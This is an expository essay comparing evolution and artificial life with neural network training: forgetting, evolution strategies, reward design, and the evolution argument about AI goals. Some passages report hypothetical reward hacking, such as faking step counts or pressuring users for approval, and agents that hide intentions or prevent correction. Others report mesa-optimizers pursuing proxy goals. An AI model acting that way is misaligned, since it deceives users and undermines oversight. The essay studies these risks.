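Gradient descent doesn't mutate weights at random. Its steps are noisy because each uses only a sample of the data, but a weight that doesn't affect the outputs for that sample has a slope of zero and doesn't change. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so changes persist. In that limited sense training has inheritance, though in a single lineage that never branches. Training doesn't penalize unused weights unless the developers add a penalty called weight decay.

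| Effect | What it needed in digital organisms | Whether training one network has it | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speciation | Branching lineages, an advantage for rare types, and something that stops a generalist from replacing the specialists | No | Absent |
| Niche formation | Several types whose rewards depend on one another | Only if developers train several networks or sub-networks together | Shared mechanism where they do |
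| Trait loss | Random mutation without selection, changes that help one trait and harm another, or a cost for unused parts | No random mutation, but the harmful side effects occur, and weight decay adds a cost | Shared mechanism, except for mutation accumulation |
| Trade-offs | A limited budget, or functions that share parts | Yes | Shared mechanism |

### Networks that divide the work

Researchers can supply some of the missing features by training several networks in a shared world. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) spread 960 simulated individuals over 60 "islands", each running its own copy of a game. The members of each species shared one neural network, which learned from all their experiences. After each game, a species became more likely to send its members to islands where they had earned more reward. Success therefore led to crowding,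 which could change which behaviour earned the most reward.

In one game, agents ate two types of shrub, each of which slowed the other's growth. A specialist in one type therefore helped specialists in the other by clearing away competing plants. An agent earned more for each successive shrub of the same type, up to 250 points, but only 1 point when it switched. Populations with four species earned more than populations with one, both in total and per individual. A single species had to fit both diets into one network, along with a rule for deciding which agent should eat what.

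The four species also had four networks between them, so extra capacity may explain part of the advantage. Leibo and colleagues fixed the number of species and the total number of individuals in advance, and they built in a penalty for switching. No species split in two, but within those limits the networks moved into different niches for the same reason organisms do, because each one's best diet depended on what the others ate.

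In a second game, crowding changed where agents learned to settle. Each agent controlled a simulated clam that swam until it chose to settle, then stayed in place and filtered food. Rich patches lay more than ten steps from the start, but an agent that settled later without finding one earned less, so agents trained alone learned to settle at once. A bonus for curiosity didn't reliably change this. On crowded islands, clams whose shells touched got no food, so agents learned to spread out and eventually found the rich patches. They still swam to the patches when the researchers tested them alone. Agents trained in groups fixed at 32 also found the patches, though apparently less consistently, so much of the effect came from crowding rather than from changes in population size.

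The hide-and-seek experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2019 used opponents instead of crowding. As Bejjani and colleagues describe it, reinforcement learning trained both sides, and a small number of hiders learned to use nearby objects to evade seekers. Each side's improvements changed the problem for the other, as they had for Sims's creatures fighting over a cube. The designers assigned the two roles, so the experiment isn't an example of speciation. The Neural MMO framework comes closer to a minimal objective, since it trains agents only to survive. But it caps the population, at 128 in the published experiments, and agents pass nothing on to a next generation.

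A single large model can also contain specialists. A mixture of experts has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Training mainly changes the experts that the router picked, so an expert with a slight early lead may receive more text, improve faster and then receive even more. Designers usually counter this with a rule that steers text towards underused experts. The rule favours these experts as depleted resources favoured rare types in Chow's experiments, but here designers have to add the advantage themselves.

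### Why reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, that earn the same reward. A very simple model has one adjustable score for each possible answer, and a higher score makes that answer more likely. Reinforcement learning raises the score of answer *k* in proportion to

$$p_k\,(r_k - \bar{r})$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the answer, $r_k$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the model's average reward. A and B have the same reward, but the more common one has the larger $p_k$, so its score rises faster. If the model starts by giving A twice as often as B, following this gradient leads to these probabilities:

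| Wrong answers | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| 1% | 88% | 11% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% | 23 |

Natural selection between two equally fit types would leave the ratio at 2, apart from drift. The gradient instead puts the rarer type at a disadvantage, the reverse of negative frequency-dependent selection. Both processes can end with one type almost everywhere, though for different reasons. In a real language model, answers share weights, so the effect could be larger or smaller. Designers can also counteract this effect. For example, Leibo and colleagues added a bonus that kept some members of each species on less rewarding islands.

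### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often damages abilities that a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It resembles the loss of unrewarded functions in Avida, but it can't be mutation accumulation, since gradient descent doesn't move weights that have no effect on the new task. The damage comes from weights that affect both tasks. After one small step on the new task, the error on the old task changes by approximately

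$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The dot product multiplies each weight's slopes on the two tasks and adds up the results. Learning the new task improves the old ability if the dot product is positive and worsens it if negative, and training on the new data does not repair the damage. The mechanism is the same as in Avida: antagonistic pleiotropy combined with an absence of selection for the old ability. But sharing code with EQU protected OR from decay in Avida, whereas sharing weights with a new task can either protect an old ability or damage it.

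The amount of forgetting also depends on the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also fine-tuned a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning, then tested them on unrelated tasks. The reinforcement-learning versions improved on the new task while their older abilities barely changed. The supervised versions lost older abilities when they reached similar scores, and in mathematics those abilities declined sharply even when the improvement was small.

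Forgetting depended mainly on how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance with the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer *y*. To test the idea cheaply, they built a small task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and any digit of the same parity counts as correct. In the example below, the picture shows a 4, and the two retrained networks are equally accurate:

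| Answer | Original network | Retrained network 1 | Retrained network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 40% | 79.2% | 1% |
| "8" | 10% | 19.8% | 98% |
| An odd digit | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.61 | 3.20 |

Supervised training can produce either network, depending on the labels. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the network already gives and changes how often it gives them, so it tends to end closer to the first network. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small task and 71% in the language models.

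Shenfeld and colleagues then chose supervised labels that kept the KL divergence as small as possible, and training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training a supervised model on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. The answers the network learned therefore mattered more than the algorithm. Their theory predicts that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning finds the correct solution closest to the original model. The calculation with answers A and B doesn't quite fit this prediction, because the closest correct solution would have kept the ratio at 2.

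*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares several tasks and model families, and also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to training on the model's own outputs. It suggests that supervised training could gain much of the benefit by collecting new outputs from the model at the start of each pass through the data.

KL divergence may not fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares a model's internal circuits, the groups of components that together perform a function, before and after it learned to answer science questions. Supervised training taught the task faster but disrupted more of the original circuits, and KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting. These results come from one 3-billion-weight model, so they support looking inside networks more than they refute the earlier rule.

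### Weight decay and unused parts

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Useful weights recover because the gradient pushes them back up, but a weight that no longer affects the error keeps shrinking. If the step size is *η* and the strength of the decay is *λ*, its half-life in steps is about

$$t_{1/2} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda}$$

With a step size of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight takes about 69,000 steps to halve. A fine-tuning run of 300 steps would shrink it by only 0.3%, so at these settings weight decay can't explain forgetting in short runs. It could matter over a long pre-training run. Weight decay resembles the pressure for shorter programs in Tierra, since both penalize parts that do nothing, but the penalty depends on a weight's size instead of copying time.

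Weight decay doesn't always remove duplicates. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of weights, its strength is the product of those weights, and the total strength must be 1. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. The table compares the smallest possible penalty when one chain supplies all of that strength with the smallest possible penalty when two identical chains each supply half.

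| Weights in each chain | One chain | Two chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |

Whether a network keeps a duplicate under weight decay depends partly on how many layers the signal passes through. The penalty favours duplicates when each chain has one weight, makes no difference when each has two, and favours a single chain when each has three. In the earlier genome example, by contrast, a backup that did nothing new always decayed.

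### Evolution strategies and random drift

Evolution strategies train a network without calculating gradients, which makes them a useful comparison. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights. At each step, their program tested 30 copies of the model, each with small random changes to every weight. It then updated the model by

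$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

where *N* is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_n$ is the random change in copy *n*, $Z_n$ is its reward relative to the other copies, and *α* sets the size of the update. The model moves towards the changes in copies that scored above average and away from the changes in those that scored below. The program then discards all 30 copies. None of them founds a lineage, so the population can't split into species.

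Qiu and colleagues reported that this method easily beat GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two of the same models and got different results. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested a newer model.

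| Team | Model | Evolution strategies: Countdown accuracy | GRPO: Countdown accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 78.6% | 74.5% |

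GRPO scored almost four times as high on the same Qwen2.5 model in the second study, so the original gap was probably due largely to how the team had set up GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in software, settings or evaluation as possible causes. Across these results, neither method was consistently better at learning the task.

Evolution strategies and GRPO differ more clearly in how they affect abilities a model already has. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its score on a test of everyday reasoning kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the reasoning score stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues trained models on four tasks in turn. In their single run with a Llama model, evolution strategies raised Countdown accuracy to 37.4%, but it fell to 20.3% after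 training on the other three tasks. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

Hoy and colleagues explain the difference by random drift. Most directions in which the weights can move have almost no effect on the task, so nothing corrects the random changes there. In *d* such directions, the expected squared distance from the starting point after *T* steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

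Their settings were *α* = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and about 4 billion weights. If every direction counts as one without effect, the formula predicts the measured distances almost exactly:

| Steps of evolution strategies | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO at the same stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

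Almost all of the movement was therefore drift. Many of the directions that don't matter to the new task may still matter to an old one. If *C* is the total curvature of the old task's error in those directions, and the model starts near its best performance on the old task, drift should raise the old error by about $\alpha^2TC/2N$. This increase grows with every step, even after the model has stopped learning, which fits the continuing decline that Abdi and colleagues observed.

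Evolution strategies thus share the mechanism of mutation accumulation, and Hoy and colleagues point to similar random walks in the evolution of the influenza virus. Evolution strategies average the changes from all the copies, so using more copies reduces this drift. The average rate at which neutral mutations take over a population, by contrast, does not depend on population size.

Distance still predicts damage imperfectly. On a test of general knowledge, the Qwen3 model lost 3.7 percentage points under evolution strategies and gained 0.8 under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, it gained 2.2 points under evolution strategies and lost 1.3 under GRPO. For a given distance, GRPO's changes also harmed general abilities more, because they were concentrated in directions that strongly affect the model. They damaged general knowledge less mainly because they were so small.

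When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols if there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. Evolution strategies produced none, even without such a penalty. The team suggests this is because the method favours weights whose neighbours also do well, so a trick that works only at one isolated setting of the weights counts for less.

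### Selection below the noise

Drift also limits selection's ability to act on small fitness differences. In a population of *N* organisms, a fitness difference much smaller than 1/*N* has little influence on which type spreads. Population geneticists call this limit the drift barrier.

A more speculative argument uses the drift barrier to explain how agents form. Parts of an organism can work against the whole as long as the damage stays below the barrier. Parts whose separate effects are too small for selection to improve can become subject to selection if they act through a shared component. Selection then refines the group as a unit, which makes it harder to break up. On this view, an agent is a coalition of parts that still work against each other where the damage is too small for selection to remove.

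Evolution strategies illustrate how many weak parts can respond together, because they can steer a network's weights as a group with almost no control over any one of them. If all 4 billion weights matter equally and the reward follows the gradient perfectly, the expected movement along the gradient in one step with 30 copies is about 5.5 times the random movement in that direction. For any single weight, the expected movement is only about 1/11,500 of the random movement.

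Gradient descent needs such grouping much less, because it calculates a separate slope for each weight. Sampling noise can still hide small slopes, but it doesn't depend on the size of a population. Evolution strategies do share the noise mechanism with artificial life. The final step of the argument also requires groups that reproduce together and compete with other groups, and ordinary training has no such groups to become new units of selection. The idea that circuits inside a trained network form anything like coalitions remains a conjecture.

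### When an apparent trade-off can be trained away

Forgetting can make two abilities look incompatible when they are not. Suppose task A requires an output of 1 and task B requires −1. A network with only one weight for both tasks can't satisfy both. Now add a separate weight for each task, so that the output is the sum of the shared weight and the one for the current task. With all weights starting at zero, gradient descent gives these squared errors:

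| Network | Training | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight only | A, then B | 4 | 0 |
| Shared weight only | A and B mixed | 1 | 1 |
| Shared and separate weights | A, then B | 0.56 | 0 |
| Shared and separate weights | A and B mixed | 0 | 0 |

The smaller network has to trade performance on one task for performance on the other, and mixing the data only changes the balance between them. The larger network has enough capacity for both tasks, but it partly forgets A when it trains on B alone, because that training also changes the shared weight. In this example, a network needs both enough capacity and mixed data to learn both tasks without doing worse at either.

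In their review of earlier research, Shenfeld and colleagues report that larger language models and more pre-training data reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it. Their own experiments show that how much a model forgets can also depend heavily on how it is trained. For each training method, they plotted the best combinations of new and old abilities that any version of the model achieved. The supervised versions formed a steep curve that looked like a trade-off, but reinforcement learning reached better combinations starting from the same model. The curve therefore showed the limit of supervised training, not of the network. Draghi's simulated organisms likewise seemed to face a trade-off only because of the path by which they had improved.

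Mixing in old data can't always prevent a model from losing earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues note that a general model has too many earlier abilities for anyone to measure them all, so developers may not know which data to include. But training on one task doesn't always make a model worse at another. When Hoy and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a model on Countdown and then on mathematics, its accuracy in chemistry rose from about 64% to 69% before it had seen any of the chemistry training data.

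## Whether a single reward is enough for general abilities

Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind propose in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward, a much bolder claim than any in artificial life. The reward is a single number that an agent receives at each moment, and the agent aims to make the total as large as possible.

The dispute over this proposal involves three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a single reward can produce many abilities. The second is that this will happen in practice, with learning methods that people can build. The third is that people can specify what they want as a reward, which does not follow from either of the others. Silver and colleagues argue for the first and conjecture the second. They mention the reward hypothesis, the idea that rewards can represent all goals, but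 distinguish it from their own proposal.

### A rich world, a simple reward and a capable learner

The argument starts from the premise that in a complicated enough world, an agent needs many abilities to collect much reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember where it put them, and bluff other squirrels so they don't steal them.

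Silver and colleagues apply this reasoning to harder cases. Perception helps an agent collect reward because mistaking a crocodile for a log can be fatal, and the agent must also learn when a closer look is worth the effort. Other agents are part of the environment, so an agent that can predict and influence them will usually collect more reward. Language helps it heed warnings, give instructions and negotiate for food. Because all these abilities serve to increase the same reward, nobody has to work out separately how to combine them.

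The reward can be very simple. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. They argue that many different rewards should lead to similar abilities, because the world makes the same abilities useful for many purposes. This is a stronger claim than that designers can produce an ability by rewarding it directly.

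The argument also depends on a capable learner, which Silver and colleagues define as one that succeeds in maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms nobody has discovered. This makes part of the conclusion true almost by definition, because if no agent can earn a high reward without language, any agent that earns one has language. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim so vague as to be almost meaningless. That criticism is fair to the definition, but not to the conjecture that agents learning by trial and error will develop general intelligence in practice, because the conjecture could turn out to be false. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience such agents would need.

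### Testing the premises with evolution

"Reward is Enough" uses natural intelligence as its most important example. It treats reproductive success as one possible reward, which shaped the brain a baby is born with. Learning from internal rewards, such as relief from hunger, then helps explain how that brain becomes an adult's. This is good evidence that one simple measure of success can lead to many abilities. But selection for reproductive success also produced bacteria, which thrive in the same world without language or planning. Intelligence is one way to succeed in a rich world, but there may be easier ways.

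In artificial life, a learner can easily find a shortcut. The organisms that Schmidgall and Hays evolved to play Pong survived by keeping the paddle in one spot, even though the game seemed to demand tracking and anticipation. Similarly, the pebble collector would need to understand tides only if it had no easier way to get more pebbles.

The Avida results partly support the idea that the exact reward doesn't matter much. EQU still evolved when any one or two of the simpler rewards were missing, but never when all of them were.

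The populations rewarded only for EQU also cast doubt on the premise about the learner. Silver and colleagues write that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its reward, any ability its environment repeatedly demands must eventually appear. These populations kept improving but never found EQU. One could reply that a sufficiently capable learner would not get stuck like this, but then the argument assumes the hardest part, which is having a learner that can reach these abilities.

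These cases seem to differ in whether partial abilities bring any reward. An animal with slightly better eyesight finds slightly more food, so reproductive success favours many small steps towards good vision. In the EQU-only world, partial progress towards EQU brought no reward. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, received no reward until the end of a game, then +1 for winning or −1 for losing. It still learned openings, tactics and endgames. It trained by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was, and even a small improvement won more games. A single reward can therefore work well when small improvements raise it. Silver and colleagues partly accept this, saying that an agent facing a very long stream of experience can't learn without intermediate feedback.

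### Conflicting goals and changing priorities

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward. They agree that one number can be enough for knowledge, imitation and the basic use of language. But an intelligent agent also has to balance conflicting goals, and they argue that it should receive a separate reward for each.

Silver and colleagues suggested that one number could represent a weighted combination of goals. But a fixed weighted sum can never select some of the best available compromises, those on parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards. Suppose a kitchen robot has three possible plans. Scrubbing everything scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, doing nothing scores 0 and 10, and cleaning gently scores 4 on both. No plan beats another on both measures, so all three are on the front. The table shows their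 weighted totals.

| Weight on cleanliness | Weight on quiet | Scrub everything | Do nothing | Clean gently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

With a weight of *w* on cleanliness, scrubbing scores 10*w* and doing nothing scores 10(1 − *w*). The two scores always average 5, so at least one is higher than gentle cleaning's 4. If gentle cleaning scored 6 on both measures, it would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

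This limit applies to weighted sums, not to every single-number reward. Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0 and 16, which selects the gentle plan. But the robot would need a reward based on the whole night's results, because adding separate rewards for cleanliness and quiet can't give the same result as multiplying the scores. The limit also matters less if the owner cares only about averages. A robot that scrubs and rests on alternate nights averages 5 on both measures, which is better than cleaning gently every night.

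Some goals can't be expressed even with more flexible formulas. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a strict priority, where any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed. No single number can represent this order if both quantities vary continuously. If each has only a few levels, a weighted sum can represent it by giving safety a large enough weight.

Their argument about changing priorities is more practical. If cleanliness and quiet are weighted equally, a robot that receives a total reward of 5 can't tell whether it earned the points for cleanliness or for quiet. If a new baby then makes quiet more important, the robot has to learn again from new rewards. A robot that recorded the two scores separately could recalculate the value of each plan immediately.

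Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. They accept that evolution optimises a single objective, reproductive fitness, but point out that animals have many drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Even if the brain compares these drives on a common scale, they argue, their relative value changes, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. They conclude that no single reward could combine such drives. This doesn't follow, because a reward can depend on how hungry the animal is. In the earlier calculation, the relative value of foraging and defence also changed with the level of danger, even though there was only one measure of success.

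They concede that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution gave animals their drives. Their remaining argument, which is about engineering, is better. If designers already know that a self-driving car must balance travel time, energy use and harm, they will probably find it easier to specify these separately than to design one number that captures them all. Separate scores also help people see which compromise the car made when something goes wrong.

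### Which tasks a reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked the more basic question of whether every task has a suitable reward. They studied Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier. A designer could describe a task by listing the acceptable policies (complete rules for how to act), ranking policies, or ranking possible sequences of events. For each kind of description, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

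To illustrate one of their examples, suppose a robot visits two rooms once each and leaves the lamp in each room on or off. The designer wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't mind which. Let the rewards be *a* for on and *b* for off in the first room, and *c* for on and *d* for off in the second.

| First lamp | Second lamp | Acceptable | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | *a* + *d* |
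| Off | On | Yes | *b* + *c* |
| On | On | No | *a* + *c* |
| Off | Off | No | *b* + *d* |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

One solution is to let the robot observe the state of the first lamp from the second room, so that the designer can reward it there for making the opposite choice. Another is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a set of Markov rewards can always pick out the acceptable policies, provided that the policies involve no randomness. Here the designer could count the lamps that are on and the lamps that are off, and require at least one of each.

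Abel and colleagues found such tasks when they generated random lists of acceptable policies for very small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the lists had no suitable reward, and these lists became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward in any finite environment, or determining that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both. Designers who don't know where an agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose a reward that correctly specifies their task.

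*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Bowling and colleagues, sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from these conditions that a reward can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Values are incommensurable if no common scale measures them. For example, someone who thinks privacy and convenience have no common scale can still write a reward that trades one for the other, but that reward won't express their view.

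### "The Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton revised part of their position in a 2025 essay, "The Era of Experience". Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reported that the essay comes from a forthcoming MIT Press book and presents learning from experience as the next phase of AI. Silver and Sutton still suggest that one signal from the world, such as profit or energy use, might be enough for broad intelligence, but they accept that an agent pursuing one fixed signal would not reliably do what its users want.

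They propose a reward that changes. A neural network would combine signals from the world according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and would adjust the combination if the user was dissatisfied. This partly answers the objection about changing priorities, although the agent still receives only one number at a time.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that such agents could become extremely capable and disputes only that people could direct them safely. An agent rewarded for the user's recorded steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the user's approval, the agent could pressure the user to approve. Adjusting the mix of reward signals doesn't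 help if every available mix has such a loophole.

Developers can often fix a bad reward after seeing what it produces. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to hide its intentions or prevent the correction. He bases this on reasoning about algorithms, not on experiments with such an agent. His argument is strong against the proposal as Silver and Sutton sketched it, because they don't explain how to close the loopholes in a reward. He has weaker support for predicting that every reward available to their method would be dangerous, since he offers only examples and a challenge to propose a better one. He thinks a safe reward probably exists but nobody has found it.

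### Language models and what they already know

Reinforcement learning on language models has produced abilities that nobody rewarded directly. When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model, released in January 2025, it rewarded correct answers and a required format. The model began to reason at greater length and recheck earlier steps, although DeepSeek had not rewarded checking directly. The checking appeared because it helped to earn the reward, as Silver and colleagues would predict.

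However, R1-Zero had already learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it written by people checking their own work. Training on text also produces many abilities from one simple measure, the accuracy of predictions. But people with those abilities wrote the text, so this training doesn't show that an agent could acquire them from reward alone. In April 2025, Byrnes judged that the abilities of language models at that time came overwhelmingly from training on text, with a small but growing contribution from reinforcement learning. He didn't measure the two contributions.

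The earlier training matters so much because it makes some success likely from the start, much as the simpler functions put useful parts of EQU in place. Suppose developers use GRPO with groups of five answers to each question. If the model answers correctly one time in five, at least one of the five answers will be right for 67% of questions. If it answers correctly one time in a thousand, this falls to 0.5%. When all five answers are wrong, they receive equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

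Researchers also add intermediate rewards. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes search agents, which look up information before they answer. Each attempt earns a score from 0 to 1 for its answer, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding relevant information. If five attempts with wrong answers earn bonuses of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the average bonus is 0.07. The last two are above average, so the agent learns to search more like it did in those attempts.

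The bonus also changes the goal slightly. A completely correct answer always gets a higher total than a completely wrong one, but an answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search gets a total of 0.75, which is more than an answer that scores 0.7 after a useless search.

A clearer test of the 2021 conjecture would start without human data. Even AlphaProof, the mathematics program that Silver and Sutton use as an example, was given about 100,000 formal proofs by people before reinforcement learning began. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes a plan by Silver's new company to use reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, and success at Go is only limited evidence that the plan will work, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. If an agent trained this way learned to use language with other agents, that would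 be much better evidence for the conjecture than any result from a model that began with human text.

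## What evolved systems imply about the goals of trained AI

An agent that learns many abilities from one reward may still not pursue that reward. People are the usual example. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, but people want food, friendship and comfort for their own sake, and many use contraception. The argument from evolution extends this to AI:

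1. Selection on reproduction alone produced animals with many drives, and spreading their genes is not itself one of those drives.
2. Training a neural network resembles selection in the respects that caused this.
3. So training on one objective may produce a system with goals that differ from it.

A goal here means a standard inside the system that it uses to choose what to do. It is easy to accept that such a goal may differ from what the system was selected or trained for. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, agrees that evolution shows this mismatch can happen. People disagree about how likely it is in AI and how much harm it would do.

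### Two versions of the argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the more cautious version. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimizer. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and it could produce a network that is also an optimizer. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

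Developers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is the goal the network learns to pursue. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs during training can persist. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and the doors are the only red things in the training mazes. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will behave identically there, but differently in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

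Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might tend to produce a substitute goal, or proxy. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while one who dislikes pain needs no such reasoning. Proxies save computation, especially in a complicated world, so training there may favour them.

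The team notes two limits to the comparison between evolution and AI training. First, plants and most other organisms follow inherited rules of thumb without doing any search, so selection often produces organisms that have no goals. Second, DNA specifies a brain only indirectly, which may favour compact solutions such as a general ability to search, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. The team calls evolution an evocative analogy and doesn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

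Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the analogy more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily until people invented fast food. A small difference between what people pursued and what selection favoured became a large one once technology improved. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website, answers the objection in its title by arguing that these people love their children but don't care about genes as such. It adds that people have welcomed every technology that gave them more of what they like, including sex without reproduction, and would probably give up their genomes too for longer and healthier lives.

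This version needs an extra step. After training instils proxies, a more capable system must find ways to satisfy them that no longer serve the original objective. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book supports such claims with parables and analogies instead of evidence.

### Selecting genomes and training minds

Quintin Pope's objection is that evolution and training act on different things. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he divides every learning system into three levels:

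| What the level does | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations |

Evolution changes the genome, but what an animal learns is stored in its neural connections and is lost when it dies, except for what others have learned from it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genome once. Gradient descent changes a model's weights directly, so developers act on the part of the model where any goals would be stored.

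Pope concludes that the usual story about ice cream compares the wrong things. People worry that an AI system will behave well in training and then differently in use, which would be one trained system facing new inputs. Modern people and hunter-gatherers are more like separate copies of a learning system trained on different data, because modern people's brains learned in the modern world from the start. Two such copies will usually differ more than one trained system does when its inputs change, so reasoning from human history is likely to make us too pessimistic about AI.

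Pope also draws a simple lesson from the ice cream example, that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. Eating ice cream triggers an inherited reward, so people come to like it and seek it out. Evolution could not have removed that reward before ice cream existed, but developers can choose what they reward. Pope admits that avoiding bad rewards isn't easy when they come from a learned model whose details nobody knows.

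Pope says a developer could repeat evolution's failure for the same reasons only by building an inner learner whose objective omits human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He sees no reason for anyone to do this, and concludes that the gap between human values and genetic fitness is not evidence about AI.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this standard is too strict. If understanding the cause of one past event made it irrelevant to any case with a different mechanism, we would have to throw out most comparisons with the past. This is a fair reply to Pope's broadest claim but a weaker defense of the ice cream example, because he has given a specific reason why that example exaggerates the danger.

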